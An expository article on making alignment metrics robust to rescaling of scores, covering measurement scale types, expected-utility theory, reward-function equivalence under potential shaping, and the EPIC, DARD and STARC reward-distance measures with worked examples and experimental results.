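# Making alignment metrics robust to rescaling and reparameterization of outcomes

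## What does it mean for an alignment metric to depend on the scale?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. An alignment metric is a procedure that turns evidence about a system's behaviour into a verdict, usually that one system is better aligned than another or that a system meets some threshold. Nearly all such metrics use numbers. For example, a person rates an answer 4 out of 5, a trained model gives the same answer 2.7, and a script averages the results over a thousand prompts. Those numbers are partly set by convention. The rating form could have run from 0 to 100, or put "excellent" at 10 and "good" at 4, and the people filling it in would have held the same opinions. A metric depends on the scale if such a change can alter the verdict even though the opinions and answers stay the same.

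### From preferences to scores

An outcome is anything that someone can prefer or score, such as one answer from a chatbot, the transcript of a long task or a state of the world. A preference compares two outcomes without giving either a number. Developers collect preferences by showing people a prompt with two answers and recording which answer they pick. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting dataset as a long list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. These picks are opinions formed under instructions and time pressure. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The simplest summary of such data is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's output to another's.

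For training, developers usually want a number for every answer, including answers nobody has compared. So they train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the formula fit the recorded picks as well as possible, and nobody supplies a "true" score. Only the gap enters the formula, as both *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) point out, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction.

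Scores also come from reward functions and from language models acting as judges. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome, and training pushes the agent to make the total as large as possible. Language models acting as judges grade text directly. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), for instance, used several models to rate how strongly a text expresses a given human value, from −10 to 10. All these scores need to be checked against the idea of utility, which in economics is a number that represents how good an outcome is from someone's point of view.

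### Scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. Its members argued for seven years without agreeing, mostly because they meant different things by "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, S. S. Stevens (1946) proposed a way to resolve the disagreement. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and he sorted the rules into four classes. The classes differ in how much the numerals can be changed and still serve their purpose.

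Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, as Hand notes in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), so no conclusion about lengths should depend on which unit is used. Changes that convert one legitimate set of numbers into another are called admissible transformations. The table lists Stevens's four classes, and its last column follows *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025), which applied them to AI.

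| Scale | Admissible transformations | Everyday example | A summary it permits | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Most common class | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any monotone (strictly increasing) transformation | Hardness of minerals | Median | Place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Positive affine: multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean | A statistically estimated capability score |
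| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | Coefficient of variation | Energy use |

Each row of the table permits fewer transformations than the row above it, so more statements stay true under all of them. For example, the median item stays the median under any monotone transformation, but an item at the mean is guaranteed to stay there only if the transformation is affine.

Suppes and Zinnes, in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a test for single statements. A numerical statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. The claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's is true if the temperatures are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, but false in Celsius, where the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8 and the ratio is 1.15. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the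 readings on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in either unit.

The test applies to whole statements, not to arithmetic operations. On an interval scale, "January was warmer on average than February" is meaningful and "Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures together exceed Wednesday's" is not, although both involve adding temperatures. The same applies to chatbot scores. If one system averages 3 and another 2.8 on an interval scale, the first still has the higher mean after any admissible change of scale. The claim that it is 7% better doesn't hold up, because adding 10 to all the scores shrinks the lead to under 2%. Thresholds need similar care. If a threshold is a fixed number, adding a constant to the scores can move a system from below it to above it. If it is the score of a reference answer, it shifts along with the other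 scores.

Bradley-Terry scores don't fit neatly into any row of the table because their scale type depends on the formula used. With the formula above, one may add a constant to all the scores but not double them, since doubling changes a predicted 73% to 88%. Measurement theorists call this a difference scale. Suppes and Zinnes showed that other formulas fit the same choice probabilities equally well. If each score r is replaced with v = e^r, the probability becomes v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)). One may then multiply all the v's by a constant but not add to them, which makes this a ratio scale. Suppes and Zinnes saw no objective ground for choosing between the two formulas beyond convenience of calculation. A statement such as "answer a's score is twice answer b's" can therefore pass the test under one formula and fail it under the other, so anyone who reports it should also give the formula.

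Few quantities in this field have a real zero, apart from ones like energy and training time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to build 18 scales for the demands a task makes, with 0 meaning no demand at all. For preferences, it is hard even to say what zero would mean. For most alignment metrics, the open question is whether the numbers are ordinal or interval. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were only ordinal, and strictly, nobody should average ordinal scores. He also granted that people average them anyway and often learn something, and statisticians still dispute how binding the rule is.

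### What gambles add to a ranking

An ordinal utility function represents only the order of preferences, while a cardinal one also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Steele and Stefánsson's encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains how to get this extra information, using the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 900. Further choices among holidays the traveller is certain to get only confirm the order.

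Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed asking about lotteries. The analyst offers the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and varies p until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.75, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. So if Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has to get 0.75; if they get 1 and 5, Bangkok has to get 4. The analyst can choose any zero and unit, and the traveller's choices then determine the other values.

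This reasoning assumes that people value a lottery by its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if M is at least as good as L, and N is at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. A person's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet these conditions if and only if the person ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some function u. Any other function v that produces the same ranking in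 this way has the form v = a × u + b, with a greater than zero.

The reason for that last part is visible in the holiday example. The indifference point of three quarters equals (u(Bangkok) − u(Amsterdam)) / (u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam)), which is a ratio of gaps. Choices among gambles reveal ratios of gaps, and the positive affine transformations are exactly the order-keeping changes that leave all of those ratios alone. Choices among sure outcomes reveal no such ratio, so every monotone transformation remains open. (Some economists have built cardinal utility without lotteries. The extra information still has to come from somewhere, for example from people judging which of two improvements is larger.)

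This matters for alignment metrics because an AI system is a lottery. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) explain this for systems that generate text in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. Prompts arrive with certain frequencies and the system produces each possible answer with some probability, which together give a probability distribution over answers. Averaging an annotator's ratings of a system's answers estimates the expected utility of that lottery. The estimate reflects the annotator's preference between systems only if the ratings are cardinal and the annotator's preferences satisfy the four conditions.

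People's preferences may not meet the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give a case where independence fails. A company compares two chatbots that never produce offensive text and prefers one of them. If both are mixed with a small share of output from a third system that does produce offensive text, the company may find both unusable and stop caring which is better, although their expected utilities still differ. Continuity is also open to doubt. It implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth accepting for a modest gain, and someone may well refuse to accept any chance of a catastrophe. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people who would never gamble their lives for $10 still cross the street to pick up a $10 bill. Their refusal is sincere, but their behaviour suggests that they do trade tiny risks of death for small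 benefits. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem gives each person a separate scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, so it doesn't justify adding one person's utilities to another's.

### Four ways to redescribe the same outcomes

Besides changing the numbers, evaluators can reparameterize the outcomes, which means describing the same outcomes in a different way. A metric that is robust to the first kind of change may not be robust to the second.

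How the numbers were measured determines which changes to them are admissible. If raters only ranked the answers, any strictly increasing transformation is admissible. If their choices among gambles also fixed the relative sizes of the gaps between answers, only positive affine transformations are. A metric that uses only the order of the answers is invariant under both kinds, because a strictly increasing function keeps the direction of every pairwise comparison, and those directions make up the ranking (Cheng, 2026, *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*).

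**Permuting labels.** Names carry no information about quality, so if an evaluator swaps the names "Model 1" and "Model 2", the names in the verdict should swap too. A judge that favours whichever answer is labelled A fails this requirement, however its scores are scaled.

**Splitting or merging outcomes.** Suppose a safety report covers two categories of harmful request, and a model refuses 90% of requests about fraud and 50% of those about weapons. The unweighted average is 70%. If someone splits fraud into phishing and fake invoices, each with a 90% refusal rate, the average rises to about 77% even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Merging can also distort a metric. Zhou and colleagues describe test items that combine ten simple additions and count as correct only if all ten are. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently, passes such an item only about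 60% of the time, although the item requires no more arithmetic skill than a single sum.

One can require a metric to be robust to splitting and then work out which metrics meet that requirement. Cheng does this for a related problem, how to divide credit for a ranking among the factors behind it. Splitting a factor in two should divide its credit between the parts in proportion to their size and leave every other factor's credit unchanged. The only rule that satisfies this gives each factor its size divided by the total.

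**Changing wording or features.** Rewording a request, or measuring a different set of properties of the same answer, may change the score. In the *VALUEFLOW* experiments, paraphrasing the prompt shifted direct ratings by judge models much more than it shifted rankings. This case is harder to treat mathematically than the others because the measurement procedure doesn't determine which paraphrases are admissible. Whether two wordings describe the same outcome is a judgement about content, and it depends on what is being tested. A change of tone might be noise in a test of factual accuracy but the very thing a test of politeness is meant to measure.

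Replacing the measuring instrument is different from any of these. *Rating the Raters* (2026) built a scale for hate speech from language models' annotations and compared it with one built from human annotations. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but placed some of the test items differently. Rescaling one instrument's numbers could not explain a change in order. The models and the people disagreed about some of the content, and an evaluator who treated this as a difference of units would hide that disagreement.

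### Two systems and two verdicts

A small example shows how much can depend on the numbers used to score answers. System A always produces answers that score 3. System B produces answers that score 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Suppose an evaluator then replaces the scores 1, 3 and 4 with 1, 2 and 10, which keeps their order.

| Metric | System A | System B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
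| Mean, scores 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.8 | A is better |
| Mean, scores 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 6.4 | B is better |
| Win rate | 40% | 60% | B is better |
| Median, scores 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 | B is better |

The recoding leaves the win rate alone, and B still has the higher median after it. It reverses the comparison of means. To see when this happens, write u(1), u(3) and u(4) for whatever numbers the three outcomes receive. Then

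mean of A − mean of B = 0.4 × [u(3) − u(1)] − 0.6 × [u(4) − u(3)]

so B has the higher mean exactly when the step from 3 to 4 is more than two thirds as large as the step from 1 to 3. With the original scores it is half as large, and A leads. After the recoding it is eight times as large.

No positive affine transformation can reverse the order of the means. Multiplying by a and adding b turns them into 3a + b and 2.8a + b, and the first is larger for any positive a. Both steps are multiplied by a, and b cancels, so their ratio stays at one half. If the scores are cardinal, "A has the higher mean" is a fact about the systems. If the raters gave only an order, both sets of numbers are equally legitimate and the statement is meaningless in the sense of Suppes and Zinnes. Reversals can also occur without odd recodings, since Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaging ordinary five-point ratings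 can reverse an annotator's true preference.

We could settle the case by asking the rater what chance of a 4, with a 1 otherwise, is as good as a certain 3. The original numbers imply two thirds, and the recoded ones imply one ninth. System B offers a 0.6 chance of a 4, so the rater prefers A if their answer is above 0.6 and B if it is below.

Sometimes the choice of scale doesn't affect which system has the higher mean. If, for every score, B's answers reached that score at least as often as A's, B's mean would be at least as high as A's under every monotone transformation. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance, and Perrier lists it among the ways to order AI systems by their performance. Neither system dominates in this example, because B reaches 4 in 60% of its answers and A never does, while A always reaches 3 and B does so only 60% of the time. Whenever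 each system reaches some score more often than the other, some choices of numbers favour A and others favour B.

### The cost of ignoring gaps

Comparisons based on win rates or medians come out the same under every monotone transformation of the outcomes, but they ignore how bad the worst outcomes are. System B wins 60% of its comparisons whether its bad answer in the other 40% is a clumsy sentence or a lethal dose of a medicine. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise this objection to pairwise evaluation in general, noting that people may prefer X's outputs to Y's more than half the time and still want Y if X tends to fail catastrophically.

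Whitfill and Slocum (2025) formalize the objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and a rival gives slightly more polished answers on two others. The rival wins two of the three prompts, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and each improvement in polish is worth 0.2, the first model is far better overall. Data that record only which answer won omit the sizes of these differences. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such data, however many comparisons it gets, can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of candidates and every possible preference.

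That theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't affect many particular cases. If one model gives the better answer on every prompt, the order of the answers is enough to rank the models. Usually, though, each model does better on some prompts, and an evaluator who wants severity to count has to find out how large the gaps between answers are. The metric then depends on a scale, and the evaluator needs evidence that the people whose preferences are at stake would accept the gaps the metric assigns.

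## When do two reward functions count as the same, and how can the distance between them be measured?

A chatbot's finished answer can get a single score, but an agent that steers a robot or carries out a long task collects a reward at every step and tries to make the total large. Careless rescaling is more dangerous for such an agent because a transformation that preserves the order of individual rewards can still change the order of the totals, which also depend on the gaps between rewards. Suppose an agent can earn either 3 and then 0, or 2 and then 2. The second option is better, with a total of 4 against 3. Squaring every reward is a monotone transformation here, since it keeps 3 above 2 and 2 above 0, but it makes the first option better, with a total of 9 against 8.

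Researchers usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and dynamics that give the probability of each next state after each action. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s'. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. (The example above left out discounting.) The return of a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, is the discounted sum of its rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is its average return.

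### Changes that keep every policy in its place

Some changes to a reward function look drastic and make no difference to which policies are better. Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known one, potential shaping, in 1999. It takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replaces R with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Engineers use shaping to give an agent hints. A maze with a single reward at the exit is hard to learn, but a suitable potential function Φ gives the agent a small reward for every step in the right direction.

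The terms that potential shaping adds to the reward mostly cancel over a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that after T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms goes to zero as T grows. The other depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose, so shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount. Conversely, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that only potential shaping shifts the returns of all trajectories from a given state by one constant.

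When a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In tasks that end, the same addition can change the agent's behaviour. For example, suppose that without discounting, an agent can finish in one step for a reward of 5 or in two steps for 2 each. The one-step route has the higher total, 5 against 4, but adding 2 to every step's reward gives the two-step route the higher total, 8 against 7. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) excludes this case by requiring Φ to be zero in states where the task is over.

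Positive scaling is simpler because multiplying all rewards by 5 multiplies every policy's value by 5. The third harmless change, redistribution over next states, changes the rewards for individual transitions but keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same. It is harmless because an agent's objective depends on expected reward. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 either way. Changing the rewards to 2 for X and 0 for Y leaves the expected reward at 1. Redistribution also permits arbitrary changes to the rewards of impossible transitions, since these have probability zero.

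Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that only these three changes always preserve the order of policies. In a given environment with finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Squaring the rewards is not one of these changes, so it can alter the order. The result resembles the uniqueness part of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, with scaling corresponding to multiplying utilities by a positive constant and shaping to adding a constant.

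Checking whether two rewards have the same best policies is a weaker test of whether they are the same, and it can miss differences that matter. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while a learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. The best policy under either reward is to go to A. But if A later becomes unreachable, the agent with the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice. Training also often stops short of the best policy, so the way a reward ranks the other policies matters too.

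### What each kind of data can reveal

The same list of changes helps show how much a developer can learn about someone's reward function from data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function can't be detected even with unlimited data of a given kind. Economists call a quantity partially identifiable when unlimited data would narrow down its possible values but not determine it exactly. In every row of the table, the rewards of transitions that can't happen also remain unknown.

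| Data | Changes the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy choices between full trajectories | Shaping with one value of Φ for all starting states |
| Preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | The same shaping, and positive scaling |
| Noisy choices between pieces of trajectories | No others |
| Error-free choices between pieces of trajectories | At least positive scaling, at most any monotone change of rewards that keeps zero at zero |
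| Actions of someone who usually, but not always, picks the better one | Shaping and redistribution |
| The full set of actions that are best in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

The noisy choices in the table follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with returns in place of scores. A person who chooses this way makes more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap is. Noisy choices are therefore more informative than error-free ones, which reveal only the order of the trajectories. How much error-free choices reveal about the reward function depends on which trajectories the environment lets people compare. If people can compare rewards of 3 and 0 with rewards of 2 and 2, their answer rules out squaring the rewards, but without such a comparison, squaring may go undetected.

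As Skalse and colleagues point out, noise has this advantage only with unlimited data and exactly this kind of noise, and comparisons of single answers carry information about gaps only under the same conditions. Real people may not make mistakes at the rate the formula predicts. The table shows that most of the ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy for the same environment. Error-free choices are an exception, because the order of trajectories isn't enough to identify the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

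### Why plain distance misleads

A learned reward is almost never exactly equivalent to the intended one, so a yes-or-no test of equivalence has limited use. Developers have usually trained an agent on the learned reward and then scored its behaviour with the true reward, where they had one. Training is expensive, and a bad result may be caused by the training rather than the reward. Comparing the two functions directly would avoid both problems, but it requires a sensible measure of distance.

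Suppose a world has two states, home and goal. At each step the agent chooses its next state, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The table gives four reward functions. "Arrive" gives a reward of 1 whenever a step ends at the goal. "Shaped" is Arrive plus potential shaping, with Φ = 0 at home and Φ = 4 at the goal. "Avoid" is Arrive with the sign reversed, and "Stay" rewards only remaining at the goal.

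| Step | Arrive | Shaped | Avoid | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home to goal | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Goal to home | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. From Arrive to Shaped it is √(0 + 4 + 16 + 4), or about 4.90, and from Arrive to Avoid it is √8, or about 2.83. So Avoid, which makes an agent do the exact opposite, is closer to Arrive than Shaped, which orders all policies identically. More generally, multiplying a reward by a large number can move it arbitrarily far away without changing any preference, and two opposite rewards can be arbitrarily close if their values are small enough.

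### Removing the shaping first

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which was the first method to compare rewards without training a policy. It begins with canonicalization, which means replacing all rewards that differ only by shaping with one standard representative:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

S and S' are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the evaluator chooses, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping raises Φ(s), it lowers the reward for this step out of s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the effect. The term for s' works the same way, and the last term removes a constant.

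In the two-state world, with both states equally likely, Shaped pays 1.5 on average for a step out of home, −2.5 for a step out of the goal, and −0.5 overall. The step from home to goal becomes

3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5

The canonical version of Shaped is −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, in the order of the table's rows. Arrive's canonical version is the same, and Avoid's has the opposite signs.

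EPIC then converts the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling does not change the correlation, so the distance does not depend on the choice of unit. It is 0 if the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are perfectly anticorrelated.

| Distance from Arrive | Shaped | Avoid | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 4.90 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
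| EPIC | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |

The value for Stay comes from a correlation of 0.83. Both Arrive and Stay favour going to the goal and remaining there, but Arrive ranks an agent that moves back and forth above one that stays at home, while Stay ranks the two equally low.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated point that moves along a line towards the centre. They compared a reward for being at the centre with a shaped version of the same reward, and EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. A distance based on the correlation between episode returns was 0.56, because shaping adds a constant to each return that depends on where the episode starts, and the starting points varied. A numerical search for the closest pair of equivalent rewards gave 0.58. Computing a full set of distances took 31 hours with this search and under two hours with EPIC.

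A harder test used learned rewards in a maze. The researchers trained reward models on synthetic data generated from a known true reward, trained agents on each model, and scored the agents by the true reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. One model learned from numerical labels and one from preferences between trajectories. Two others used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. The researchers wrote the last reward, "Mirage", by hand. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does.

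| Reward | EPIC, random moves | EPIC, expert moves | EPIC, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
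| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned models, the distance separates good rewards from bad ones regardless of which moves supply the data, even for the changed maze. It can fail for Mirage, because random moves rarely reach the false goal and expert moves almost never do. With either kind of move, the distance stays near zero, although an agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as any in the table. The distance detects the difference only when the data come from the mixture of moves, which gets past the wall and then wanders.

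Regret is the return an agent loses, measured by reward R₁, when it follows the best policy for R₂ instead of the best policy for R₁. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most 16K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ measures the overall size of the rewards. K is large if either best policy makes transitions that are rare in the data. Mirage is consistent with this bound. Even with K at its minimum of 1, the bound only helps at small distances, because returns can't differ by more than 2/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute reward. If all rewards are about equally large in absolute value, the bound exceeds that limit once D passes one eighth.

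### Rewards for impossible steps

EPIC pairs states at random, so it asks for the reward of transitions that may be physically impossible, such as a home robot jumping across a room. A hand-written formula gives a sensible number there. A learned reward model has never seen anything similar and may return almost anything. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a variant called the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to stay close to possible transitions:

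C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

S' is now a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S'' is a state it could reach from s'. The transitions in the last term, from S' to S'', may still be impossible, but they are at least between nearby states. DARD then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD and EPIC in a game where the agent avoids bouncing balls and on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on it did as well as agents trained on the true reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0 in both tasks under DARD, but 0.64 with the balls and 0.53 with the arm under EPIC. The next table shows results for the learned rewards, using data from random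 moves and averaged over five runs. Agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6 with the balls and 82.4 with the arm.

| Task | Reward learned from | EPIC | DARD | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | Labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Arm | Labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Arm | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In the ball task, EPIC puts two good rewards more than two thirds of the way to total opposition, and in the arm task it ranks the rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly in both tasks, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 give little indication that one reward produces a competent agent and the other loses more than half the return. The ranking is better evidence here than the size of the distance.

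DARD also needs a transition model. A model learned from data gave nearly the same distances in most cases, but with expert moves on the arm it reduced the distance for the label-trained reward from 0.184 to 0.143. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD mostly compares noise when all the steps available from a state earn almost the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps.

### Tying distance to regret

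EPIC and DARD remove the effects of shaping and scaling but not redistribution, so they can assign a nonzero distance to rewards that order all policies the same way. *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that removes the effects of all three. Each distance is calculated in three steps.

1. **Canonicalize.** Choose any fixed policy, for instance one that acts at random, and work out the value V(s) of each state under it. Then replace each reward with the expected value of R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S') over the possible next states S'. Shaping by Φ changes V(s) by exactly −Φ(s), so it cancels, and taking the expectation removes redistribution.
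2. **Normalize.** Divide the result by its size, for example its Euclidean length. This removes positive scaling. A reward that has become zero everywhere stays zero.
3. **Measure.** Take an ordinary distance between the two results.

In the two-state world with a random policy, V is 1 in both states under Arrive, and 1 at home and −3 at the goal under Shaped. Both rewards again become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5. Stay also gets the same canonical numbers as under EPIC, so half the Euclidean distance between it and either of the other two after normalizing is again 0.29. The results match EPIC's because, in this example, the agent can go anywhere and random choices visit both states equally often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a different first step, choosing the equivalent reward with the smallest Euclidean length.

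A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on regret, using a broader notion of regret than Gleave and colleagues did. Suppose training on R₂ moves an agent from one policy to another with at least as high a return under R₂. The agent's return under R₁ then falls by at most a constant times the STARC distance, as a share of the gap in R₁ return between the best and worst policies. Some such move always lowers the R₁ return by at least a smaller constant times the distance, measured the same way. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the constants are close together, so an evaluator can't use it to decide what distance is safe.

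Their case against EPIC rests on this. EPIC's guarantee measures the loss relative to the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same total. If the best and worst policies differ by 1 in total, a loss of 0.9 is close to the worst possible, however large the individual rewards are. EPIC also gives no lower bound on the loss, as a pair of reward functions in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows. Both reward only one action, the same one, in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and the other swaps the two amounts. Under any dynamics, each amounts to a fixed reward for that action and nothing else, so the two always order policies the same way. But shaping and scaling can't turn one into the other, and EPIC assigns them a nonzero distance.

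Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that EPIC lacks a lower bound on regret and argued that no distance can have one across all environments. If the agent's actions affect neither the next state nor the reward, every policy earns the same reward, so regret is zero for any pair of such reward functions. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment in advance. Which method is better therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator knows which environment the agent will act in. STARC is the better fit if so, and EPIC is otherwise.

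DARD's transformed reward need not be equivalent to the original, and nobody has proved that it preserves the order of policies. DARD was also introduced without a regret bound, and impossible transitions can still affect it. Skalse and colleagues show this last problem with a world of three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones are equivalent in that world, but the DARD distance between them is above zero.

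The same researchers generated thousands of small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and checked how well each of 223 measures correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance described above. Measuring size and distance by sums of absolute differences instead of Euclidean length raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. This choice mattered much more for EPIC's canonical rewards, where one combination of size and distance measures cut the correlation to 0.052. STARC's advantage over EPIC is consistent but moderate, and random environments may not resemble real tasks.

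The results were less reassuring when the researchers returned to the robot arm, a continuous environment where they had to estimate STARC from samples. On a scale where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite, a shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90 instead of 0. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random one 1.38 and the negated reward 1.71, which is the right order. The values are probably inflated because noise in the estimates always adds to a sum of absolute differences. An evaluator could use the estimates to rank these rewards, but a rule such as "accept anything below 0.5" would reject a reward that is equivalent to the true one.

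### When most transitions are missing

Data from real agents cover few of the transitions that canonicalization averages over. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 pairs of a starting cell and a next cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions makes fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that the sample-based version of EPIC doesn't remove all of the shaping when transitions are missing. It divides the sum of the observed rewards by the number of transitions in complete data, so a missing transition counts as a reward of zero. In a world of eight states where the unshaped reward was always 1, they applied random shaping 1,000 times and canonicalized the same transition each time. The canonicalized reward never varied with complete data, but its standard deviation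 was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

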